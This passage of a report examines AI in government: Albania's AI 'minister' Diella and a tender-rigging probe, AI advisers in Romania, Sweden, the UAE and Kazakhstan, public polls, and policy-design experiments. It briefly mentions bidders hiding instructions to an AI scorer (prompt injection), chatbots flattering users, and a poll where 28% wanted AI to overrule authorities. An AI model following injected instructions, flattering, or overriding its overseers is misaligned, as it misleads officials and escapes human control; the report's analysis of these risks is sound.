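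But the program would do nothing about a rigged specification. If only one van on the market fits the required measurements, even a perfectly impartial program will award the contract to the corrupt official's friend. It would also evaluate only the bids that arrive, so it couldn't detect that the deadline or a threat had kept a better firm away. And it would have awarded the contract months before the inspector signed for the half-empty ambulances.

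Even the scoring could go wrong. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders can learn from corrupt ones and score firms higher if they used to win through bribery. This would be worse than an ordinary error because the result would look neutral. The model could also discriminate against small firms if the training data contained few of them. If the scorer is a language model, a bidder could hide instructions to it in the bid, as a developer might have tried to sway VIC with an email. EUISS lists this trick, called prompt injection, among the risks to Diella.

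A sensible anti-corruption program would therefore use AI for more than scoring. Software that compares thousands of tenders could flag specifications that fit only one supplier, or groups of firms that seem to take turns winning. Brazil's federal comptroller already uses a system called Alice to detect fraud and manage risk. Software could also check whether suppliers met their deadlines, though Brojka's expert thought that humans must still judge the quality of the work. These tools would flag problems and leave the decision to an official, so they would not need to be ministers.

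Albania's procurement law, which parliament amended in 2024, already allows some of this. According to Brojka, the law permits AI to help draft requests for proposals, support digital auctions and a related purchasing system, help freeze and unfreeze a tender while a complaint is pending, and help monitor contracts. The list doesn't include choosing the winner of an ordinary tender, although a digital auction can rank bids automatically. The amendments don't specify which systems the government may use, how it should monitor them or which institution is liable when they fail. Brojka considers the claim that AI will reduce corruption in procurement unsubstantiated and describes Rama's announcements as "border-line PR communication".

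The government should make clear who is liable for the AI's decisions without waiting for the technology to mature. If the software wrongly rejects the best ambulance bid, the firm needs to know whom to sue. Vagueness about the technology itself may be reasonable, because few countries have much experience of AI in procurement and a law that named particular systems might soon be out of date.

### The criminal investigation at AKSHI

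AKSHI, the agency that created Diella, is under investigation for rigging tenders. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, as Shehu reported. The investigation was still under way when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

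The Albanian news report *OCCRP* summarises the fullest account, published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director and deputy director of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation that had privileged access to the agency's contracts. They allege that some of the bribes came in wine boxes filled with cash. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court had convicted any of the accused when the account appeared, and prosecutors do not suspect that anyone rigged the tenders for Diella's development.

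One abduction shows why a scoring program might have helped little. In August 2025, a month before Rama presented Diella, men in a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders organised the abduction. If they are right, the group relied on more than friendly evaluators and was prepared to use violence against a competitor who used the complaints system as intended.

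Corruption may also start higher up. Mesazhi's *Mbetet në fuqi pezullimi nga detyra i zv.kryeministres Belinda Balluku* reports that the special court suspended Albania's deputy prime minister in November 2025 over an accusation that she violated the equality of bidders in tenders. Rama's government fought the suspension in the Constitutional Court and lost. The accusation is unproven, but a minister who wanted a particular firm to win could pressure whoever writes the specification, and the software would not detect it.

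This undermines Rama's argument that a machine is safe from corruption because it has no friends, although it doesn't prove that anyone has misused Diella. AKSHI would run the system, so its staff could influence what data the system received and what happened to its output. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation interviewed for the OCCRP investigation, said the main question was who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity. Before the investigation, the government would have said that AKSHI did both.

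Defenders could reply that this is a reason to improve the agency, and that the prosecution of officials for rigging tenders by hand hardly supports continuing to run them by hand. That is fair, but an independent body would then have to control the system, publish its scoring rules and let losing bidders check the results. Much of the reduction in corruption might then come from these safeguards rather than from the AI.

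### What has happened to tenders

No published results show whether Diella, or any other AI system, has made Albanian tenders less corrupt. The government hasn't released a list of the tenders AI worked on or compared them with others. Brojka found no available assessment of the public benefit, and AKSHI had not answered her questions when she published in May 2026. Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, from more than 1,500 submissions, but the award recognized a forward-looking idea.

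The stepwise transfer Rama announced would have allowed a proper test. Some ministries, ideally chosen by lot, could have started using the software a year before the others. Researchers could then have compared how many firms bid for each contract, how prices compared with the ministry's estimates, how often costs rose afterwards and how many complaints succeeded. A fall in complaints alone would prove little, since it could mean that tenders were fairer or that firms were more afraid to complain.

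International rankings don't show what effect Diella has had on corruption. Albania came 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index for 2024 and 91st of 182 in the index for 2025. It would be unfair to blame Diella for the drop, because the index measures perceived public-sector corruption and a country's rank can fall when others improve. Diella had also been a minister for less than four months of 2025 and apparently did no procurement in that time.

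## Governments that use AI as an adviser

Romania, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates have all used AI advice at the top of government while keeping humans in office. Kazakhstan went further and gave an AI a vote on the board of its state investment fund.

Leaders have always taken advice, often from people nobody elected. A parliamentary committee can question a human adviser, and a journalist can find out who else pays them, but both would find it much harder to learn what shaped a chatbot's advice to a prime minister.

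### A mirror for Romanian public opinion

On March 1, 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced his cabinet to ION, a new "honorary adviser". RFE/RL reported that ION took the form of a full-length mirror with a deep, calm voice. At the launch, it told Romanians, "My role is now to represent you, like a mirror" (Khatsenkova, 2023, *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser*).

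ION was meant to collect social media posts and messages that citizens sent it through a chatbot or a physical robot, according to MIT Solve's *ION*, a page describing the project. It would then write summary reports for the government to consider, according to Powell (2023) in *Romania's PM unveils AI assistant*, which relayed the information from Agence France-Presse. This was a more modest job than representing anybody, and ministers would decide what to do about the reports, if anything. It puts ION at the drafting end of the scale, since a summary of complaints about hospitals doesn't propose a hospital policy. 3 Seas Europe's *How Romania Unveiled the World's First AI Governmental Assistant* claims that ION could also outline policy recommendations and simulate their results, which would have made it an adviser in the fuller sense.

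An AI that only summarises public opinion can still influence a government. Romania Insider's *Romanian government to include ION, the first AI honorary advisor* (2023) reported that ION would determine which social media posts were the most important. If 10,000 people post about fuel prices and 200 about a closing maternity ward, somebody has to decide whether to rank the issues by number of posts or by harm, and that decision affects what ministers hear about. Romania had about 9.9 million social media users at the time, roughly half its population, and anyone could have used a few hundred fake accounts to add posts. An ordinary survey of a random sample would have been a better guide to what Romanians wanted, though ION would have been better at finding complaints that no pollster had thought to ask about.

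At the launch, the website that was supposed to collect citizens' views had a video and a chat box, but Romania Insider found that it offered no interaction. It also crashed briefly. The launch reports could only describe what ION was meant to do, so they don't show that any of its summaries changed a minister's mind. Checking that would require the summaries, the posts they were based on and a record of what the cabinet did next.

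### Second opinions for Sweden's prime minister

In a 2025 interview with the business daily Dagens industri, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he regularly consulted ChatGPT and LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, for a second opinion. iAfrica quotes the kind of question he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The chatbots at most made recommendations, and he decided what to do with them. This is probably the most common way for leaders to use AI, because it takes only a phone and nobody has to announce it.

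The critics' objection became the headline of a UNN article, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. It is a weak objection to what Kristersson described. Swedes hadn't voted for his speechwriters either, and asking what other countries have tried is ordinary research that his staff could check. The objection would be much stronger if he had stopped forming his own opinion before asking AI for a second one, but outsiders can't tell whether he has.

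Simone Fischer-Hübner, a cybersecurity researcher at Karlstad University, warned that "you have to be very careful" with AI chatbots. When a prime minister types a question into a commercial chatbot, the text normally goes to computers controlled by the company that runs it. The company may store the text and, depending on the account's settings, use it to train later models. A court could order the company to hand it over, and a hacker could steal it.

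Kristersson's spokesperson replied that he did not use sensitive information. This answers the worry about secret documents, but questions can be sensitive even if they contain no secrets. Suppose a prime minister asks on Monday how other countries have taxed banks' excess profits, on Tuesday how fast the banks moved money abroad afterwards, and on Wednesday how much notice the law requires. Each question is harmless on its own, but anyone who saw all three could guess that a bank tax was coming and sell their bank shares.

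A government can reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers or by signing a contract that forbids the company to keep the text. A cheaper precaution is for staff to ask the questions from accounts that nobody would connect with the prime minister.

### One adviser across the Emirati government

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced on X that the country's National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). According to the official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*, the system would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would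 support decisions and analyse them in real time.

The announcement described the system's tasks but not its inputs. To analyse cabinet decisions as ministers make them, it would need the cabinet's papers or access to the discussion, which are far more sensitive than anything Kristersson admitted to typing. The system gives ministers analysis and recommendations but has no vote. The Emirati government has placed the system on the boards as planned, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

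The government also uses AI to draft laws. In April 2025 it approved what Middle East AI News calls a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", with a target of speeding up law-making by up to 70%. At 70%, a law that used to take ten months would take three. If drafting took less than seven of those ten months, some of the time saved would have to come from consultation or review, where people find problems with a bill.

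An AI drafter also has more influence than its low place on the scale suggests. A minister who reads a 60-page bill will argue about the clauses that look wrong, but may not notice that an exemption for small firms is missing.

Using one AI system throughout a government can also let the same mistake pass every stage of review. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. It reviews policies and legislation that federal entities submit, then makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. Suppose a federal health agency wants every clinic to employ a full-time pharmacist. The National AI System advises the agency's board, then the council that reviews the proposal, then the cabinet that approves it. If the system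 overlooks that small desert clinics can't afford a pharmacist, it will quite likely do so all three times. Three different groups of human advisers would be less likely to all miss it. The government could lower the risk by reviewing proposals with a different model from the one that helped to write them.

Depending on one supplier is also risky for more ordinary reasons. The supplier can raise the price, withdraw the model, or update it in a way that changes its advice on a tax even though the tax is the same. OpenAI cut off Victor Miller's chatbot within weeks, and he opened another account. A government that had built its cabinet procedures around one product couldn't recover so easily. Kristersson was better protected because he used chatbots from two companies and could have done without either.

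Officials described the cabinet trials that preceded the nationwide rollout as "successful", according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. But officials could call a trial successful because ministers liked the system or because it helped them make better decisions, and only better decisions would support the case for AI advice. The government has meanwhile moved beyond advice to AI that acts. In May 2026 the cabinet approved a first list of federal services to hand to AI agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government wants agents working in half of its sectors and operations within two years.

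The argument for a human-led office depends on voters or a legislature being able to remove the human. In the United Arab Emirates, hereditary rulers choose the government, and voters cannot remove it. Keeping the AI in an advisory role there protects the ministers' power to decide but gives the public no new way to hold them to account.

### A vote on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund

Samruk-Kazyna manages Kazakhstan's stakes in its railways, energy companies and other strategic businesses, with assets of about $96 billion. In October 2025 it introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board of directors with voting rights, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI has a female avatar in national dress, as Diella does, but unlike Diella it seems to have done the job its title describes, at least on paper.

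SKAI draws on regulations, the fund's internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It gives an opinion on each agenda item and then votes. By January 2026 it had taken part in six meetings of three to seven items each, so it had voted between 18 and 42 times. It voted for practically everything, as did the human directors, according to the fund's head of digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

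The government published a little of what SKAI contributed to its first board meeting. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board, had stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The percentage is correct, but calculating it takes only simple arithmetic. The same account lists 7,227 contracts for 2025 but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the year before, which looks like a misprint. Readers can't tell whether the mistake came from SKAI or from the press office.

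SKAI may have no legal right to its board seat, because Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the financial regulator about SKAI. The regulator replied that the rule applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. QAMS concluded that the appointment was unlawful, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026).

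The fund had already replied to QAMS that a special law lets the government, as the fund's sole shareholder, elect the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), the lawyer Yersain Ospanov (a different Ospanov) argued that the special law covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible, so the ordinary rule should still apply. That seems right. He also noted that directors may not delegate their work, yet a human has to upload SKAI's papers and sign its postal ballots. He advised investors to get written promises of compensation in case somebody challenged a decision that SKAI had voted on. The fund kept SKAI anyway, and Samruk-Kazyna's list of board members, *Board of Directors*, still included it in late August 2026.

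If the appointment is valid, SKAI legally holds an office, though only as one of several members of Samruk-Kazyna's board. As long as it votes with everyone else, its vote changes nothing and it is in effect an adviser. In April 2026 the stock exchange counted seven board members (KASE, *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed*, 2026), while the state news agency Kazinform named only six, all human. The seventh was apparently SKAI. If those six had split evenly over whether to sell a tenth of a state company, SKAI would have decided the sale. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, avoided this by making its boardroom AI an observer that can comment on discussions but not vote.

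Samruk-Kazyna took confidentiality more seriously than Kristersson did. SKAI runs on a supercomputer inside Kazakhstan, without access to the open internet, and uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh model owned by the country's AI ministry, so no foreign company should see the board's papers. However, Kazakhstan created the model in partnership with Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese company 01.AI, according to *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025). Because Kazakhstan owns the model, it could probably keep using it without Lee, though improving it might be harder.

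But this arrangement makes it odd to call SKAI independent. The supercomputer belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The government owns both the model and the fund, and the prime minister chairs the fund's board. Anyone who wanted SKAI to give a different opinion would have fewer outsiders to get past than if a commercial company supplied the model.

In November 2026 a court ordered the arrest of the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of corruption. He had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap". Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reported that Bektenov responded by promising stronger boards, audit committees and internal controls. The case is unproven and doesn't show that SKAI failed, because the suspected conduct may never have come before the board.

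On December 1, the day the government appointed a new chief executive of the fund, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption there (Kemelova, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026). Kazpravda's *Советы директоров портфельных компаний превратились в синекуру* (2026) also quotes him citing state auditors' finding that the fund had removed targets from its development plan when it couldn't meet them. An AI director that relies on the fund's own documents could read the edited plan and conclude that everything was on schedule.

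### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Language models tend to agree with their users. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that support what they already think. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Human advisers also flatter leaders, but a prime minister can learn over the years which aide always agrees and consult a different one.

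Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite is a sensible precaution because it invites objections. But a chatbot will argue against almost anything on request, so he would still have to judge whether the objections were any good. A leader could learn more by having an aide ask the question without revealing which option the leader prefers, then ask again with the options in reverse order, because a recommendation that changes with the wording is of little use.

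There are more innocent explanations for SKAI's voting record than flattery. Managers usually bring a board only the proposals they expect it to pass, and the human directors approved these too. SKAI also has 17 years of the board's decisions to draw on, so it may have become good at predicting what the board will approve, which is different from judging what it should approve.

The fund could test this fairly easily by giving SKAI old proposals, some that went well and some that the fund came to regret, with only the papers directors had at the time. Staff would have to remove every later document that revealed the outcome. If SKAI approved the failures as often as the successes, the board would know to ignore its vote.

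### What the public can see of the advice

Swedes know about Kristersson's chatbots because he mentioned them in an interview, and Kazakhs know roughly how SKAI votes because an official answered a question at a briefing. The board met in February 2026 to review the previous year's results and 120 investment projects, but the official account in Kazpravda did not include SKAI's opinion or vote.

Governments often keep advice secret so that officials can be frank without fearing for their careers. This reason doesn't apply to an AI adviser, which has no career, but others do, including the need to protect state secrets and negotiations. The leader may also need privacy, because a prime minister who expects to see every question in the newspapers will stop asking questions that sound stupid, even though they are often useful.

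A reasonable compromise would be for governments to publish which model they use, what instructions it has and what kinds of documents it receives, and to release the exchanges themselves some years later. If the AI has a vote, the government should also publish its opinion on each item along with the decision. Otherwise a minister can blame the AI for a decision it opposed, or keep quiet about a warning. Ablaikhan Ospanov said that SKAI had supported "practically" all the proposals, which suggests there was at least one it didn't support. The public would learn more from its opinion on that proposal than from all its votes in favor.

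## What the public says about being governed by AI

The share of people who say they would let AI make decisions that officials or other humans make now ranges from less than a tenth to about half, depending on the survey. The results differ partly because pollsters asked different people and partly because they asked about very different things, from giving AI a few seats in parliament to letting a superintelligence run the world.

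### Giving seats in parliament to an algorithm

In 2019 one in four Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The finding comes from an early survey in eight countries by IE University in Spain, reported in *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*.

Two years later the university's researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reported. About 75% of respondents in China and 51% in Europe were in favor, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

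IE University announced that "1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots", but the question was about replacing only some of them. The two surveys also don't show that support doubled in two years, because someone could easily want humans to make the important national decisions and still not mind an algorithm holding 20 seats out of 300.

Opinion in individual countries also differs widely from the European average. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) lists majorities against the idea in the United Kingdom (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). If the researchers split their sample evenly, they asked about 250 people per country, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points. Opinion in Germany might therefore have been evenly divided, but a majority in the United Kingdom clearly opposed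 the idea.

A bigger problem is that the question combined two proposals, removing some politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Many people think their country has too many politicians, and some of them would probably have agreed to the removal whatever happened to the seats. The researchers could have checked by asking a random half of the sample about abolishing the same seats instead. If 45% had supported that too, the result would have had little to do with AI.

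A later IE report found that 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. Far more Europeans accepted AI in routine public services, with 79% comfortable with AI helping job seekers and 77% in favor of using it to manage city traffic. Voting through an app is a more personal kind of delegation than electing an AI member of parliament, because a voter who regrets it can stop using the app before the next election without having to persuade many other people.

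### Chatbots against elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public could have more influence over AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its best-known result is that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The figure appears in the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

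It isn't clear what the 58% agreed to. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* says "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot than their representative, which sounds like people rated the two separately. If so, 58% might be the share who trust chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives a third version, in which 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives.

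The third version is probably a mistake, because other accounts give a much lower figure for the share who think AI could make better decisions. In the fourth round, nearly 38% of 1,052 participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. In the ninth, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project put the share at 36.6%. This figure is more useful for the question of AI officeholders, because it concerns decision-making and has hardly changed between rounds.

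Even so, these people agreed with only one step of the performance argument, that an AI "could" decide better, and did not say that it should have the job.

More surprisingly, *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants wanted an AI to break the rules or overrule the authorities when its calculations favored doing so. Such an AI would have more power than any mayor, because it could ignore the council. But the wording is broad enough that some participants may have imagined something much smaller, such as a navigation system that sends an ambulance the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

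The samples are also a reason for caution. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but its 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is too few to show what people in any one country think. Participants answer through an interface that uses AI, so people who dislike AI may be less willing to take part.

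### American polls in 2026

Americans are much less willing to let AI decide when pollsters name the decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the results of an online survey of 5,154 adults that the university led in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. The participants came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, although the researchers adjusted the results to match the population. This sampling could shift the figures by several percentage points but is unlikely to conceal majority support.

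The same survey poses a problem for people who want humans to hold office with AI support. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and only 26% would for parole. Between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used at all in these decisions. These decisions all concern an individual's future, though, and someone who opposes using AI in parole hearings might be happy for a mayor to use it on the road budget.

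In autumn 2026, Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right", not only the disasters.

In a staged interview with the chatbot Claude, *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two thirds of people asked turned down a life like that of well-cared-for pet dogs, blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. This is weak evidence about attitudes to AI in public office, because the scenario has AI doing nearly all the work as well as making nearly all the decisions, and few people like being compared to a dog. Someone could refuse for any of these reasons and still vote for an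 AI mayor with a four-year term and a council to satisfy.

Readers also have some reason to be wary of the pollster, Blue Rose. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. It cited the survey's last slide, where the stated aim was to find rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". The criticism doesn't cover the autumn poll, but a firm that tests messages for a party knows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers.

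Other polls had similar results. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a June survey of registered voters reported in The Lion's *Poll*, 77% thought AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

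None of these questions mentioned a public office. A supporter of AI mayors could tell AP-NORC that human control is extremely important and mean that voters should be able to remove the AI. Still, it is hard to read the American results as hidden enthusiasm for an AI president.

### Why the answers differ

Distrust of politicians probably explains much of the support for being governed by AI. Suppose a voter in a corrupt town rates the council two out of ten and an AI four. The voter will agree that the AI would decide better, but this is mostly a complaint about the council. An honest council would change the answer even if the AI stayed the same. CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) quotes a trust ranking from the Collective Intelligence Project that places chatbots above civil servants and faith leaders but below family doctors.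 Nobody treats the higher trust in family doctors as a reason to have them govern, so the ranking is little evidence for having AI govern.

People also answer an abstract question about "decisions on your behalf" differently from a question about parole. They can answer the abstract question with decisions in mind that they would be happy to hand over, whereas parole makes them think of a particular prisoner, perhaps a victim, and what happens if the machine is wrong. The Rutgers and Global Dialogues figures can't show how large this effect is, because one survey covered Americans and the other covered dozens of countries. To measure it, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different question.

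Small differences in wording affect poll results even when the subject stays the same. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded American polls on whether AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The share who said yes ranged from 55% to 77%.

National differences seem to be real and fairly stable. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports that in a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In 2021, Americans and Britons were also more hostile than the average European to AI members of parliament. But many continental Europeans are undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral or "don't know"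 answer about AI's merits. If a pollster lets them answer only yes or no, many of their answers will be guesses.

Party politics can change public opinion of AI independently of the technology. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers found that by August 2026 confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, though both groups had seen the same AI systems improve. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible cause, but the survey doesn't establish it.

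Finally, saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to voting for an AI. Victor Miller won about 3% of the vote in Cheyenne, far below the 37% who think AI could make better decisions for them, although he was an unknown candidate and the ballot didn't mention his chatbot. A real AI candidate would also need policies. Some of the 37% would stop supporting it once it proposed closing their library, and others would vote for their usual party instead. Support could also grow if an AI had advised a city for several years and residents liked the results. Surveys about a hypothetical AI can't predict how much support it would lose or gain in these ways.

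### Human, AI and mixed decisions compared

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, a 2020 paper by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, reports an experiment with 572 participants. Participants considered decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians and AI together. They rated how far citizens could take part, how good the process was and how good the results would be.

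Politicians alone scored best on citizen participation. On process and results, the researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate.

This fits the later American polls, in which people objected most to AI having the last word. It gives less support to the idea that AI advice would make the public trust politicians more, because the mixed arrangement did no better than the existing one on any of the three measures. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use a chatbot every day might answer differently.

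### Acceptance and the right to rule

Researchers like Starke and Lünich use "legitimacy" to mean public acceptance, or whether people see an arrangement as legitimate. Whether the arrangement has a right to rule is a separate question, and people can be wrong about it in both directions. A population might accept a ruler because state television has lied to it for 20 years, and voters who lose a fair election often refuse to accept the winner.

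If 60% of a city's residents told a pollster that they would be happy with an AI mayor, the current mayor still couldn't hand over the office on that basis. The pollster would have chosen who answered, nobody would have had to make the case against, and the answers would have no legal force. An election under a law that allowed AI candidates would be much better evidence that the residents had authorised the AI. Philosophers dispute what makes power legitimate, and therefore how much authority even an election can confer.

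By the same reasoning, the fact that 68% want humans to make all major decisions doesn't prove that an AI could never have the right to rule. It does make an AI unlikely to win an election soon, and anyone who installed one anyway would be overriding most of the public.

Public acceptance also matters to people who care only about results. Residents who resent an AI mayor may refuse to cooperate with its decisions, and their resentment is itself a bad result. An AI that makes slightly better budgets could therefore be a worse mayor overall than a human whom residents tolerate.

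Public acceptance of being governed by AI deserves less weight if people don't understand what they are accepting. Among Americans who use AI every day, 82% told the Rutgers researchers that they understood the basics of how it works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. People also choose human politicians without knowing much, but they have a lifetime's experience of what humans are like.

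Public acceptance of an AI officeholder would mean even less if the AI itself had produced it. If a city had used a chatbot to answer residents' questions for two years and then asked them whether it should be mayor, the city would need to know what the chatbot had told them about itself.

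## How well AI performs the tasks of government

No AI has run a city or a country, so nobody has tested whether one would govern better than the available human candidates. Researchers have, however, tested AI on tasks that resemble parts of the job. AI has done better than human competitors at designing a scheme for sharing money, drafting compromises, forecasting and persuading people in writing, but it has done much worse at running a shop.

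### A sharing scheme that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had an AI design a small economic policy and let people vote on it. The AI was a neural network that could do only this task, and the work predates ChatGPT.

Four people played an investment game online for real money. In each round one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same smaller number, such as 4 (in some games all four received 10). Each player secretly chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

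If the referee divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins, but that player gets back only 0.4. Selfish players therefore do best by keeping everything and collecting a share of what the others put in. When enough players do this, the fund collapses and everyone ends up poorer than if they had all contributed.

The researchers compared the AI's scheme with three traditional ones. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, one poorer player puts in all 4, and the other two put in 1 coin each. The 11 coins grow to 17.6, and the traditional schemes divide them like this:

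| Player | Coins put in | Equal shares | In proportion to coins put in | In proportion to the fraction of own coins put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Generous poorer player | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Each cautious poorer player | 1 of 4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The researchers produced the AI's scheme and tested it in five steps.

1. They recorded people playing the game under various schemes.
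2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people, because training the AI on live players would have cost too much.
3. They gave the simulated players a rule for voting. In pilot games, people's votes depended mostly on how much they got back relative to the coins they had received, so a simulated player was more likely to vote for whichever scheme paid more by that measure.
4. They trained the AI by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to win as many of the simulated votes as possible.
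5. New human players tried the AI's scheme and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final round of play.

The AI's scheme won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment in proportion to the number of coins each player put in, and 54.5% against payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player put in. It resembled the fraction-based scheme, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. When the starting coins were most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over the fraction-based scheme.

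The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI beat them with 62.4% of the vote. However, the referees had little training and were not experts in taxation.

The AI maximised votes because Koster and colleagues chose votes as its target, and they decided how the simulated voters would vote. They acknowledged that a system trained to please the majority could neglect a minority. They wrote that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", and saw the method as a way to design policies that elected humans might adopt.

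The method depended on simulated voters that resembled real people. *The AI Economist*, a separate project from the same period, trained an AI to set taxes in a simulated economy of self-interested AI agents. Koster and colleagues tested a similar approach by training a second AI on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When players received unequal numbers of coins, that AI paid mainly the three poorer players. The human in the richer role soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of players preferred the AI trained on imitations of people.

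### The same method with a different target

Three years later, much of the same team trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings over a whole game, instead of votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). The AI managed a shared pool of 200 units. In each round it gave some units to each of four players, who kept what they liked and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it ran out.

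In the first test, human players kept about 150% more under the AI than under the researchers' best scheme, and the amounts they kept were more equal. The AI gave players almost equal shares when the pool was full and favored reliable players when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the researchers' best scheme, a player who returned nothing even once never received anything again.

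The AI's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated its main features. The rule divides a fraction *w* = (pool/200)<sup>22</sup> of the pool equally and the rest according to what each player returned last time. At 180 units only about a tenth of the pool is shared equally, but at 200 all of it is. Players kept about as much under the rule as under the AI. They later earned more under a retrained AI than under the rule, but less equally. They clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

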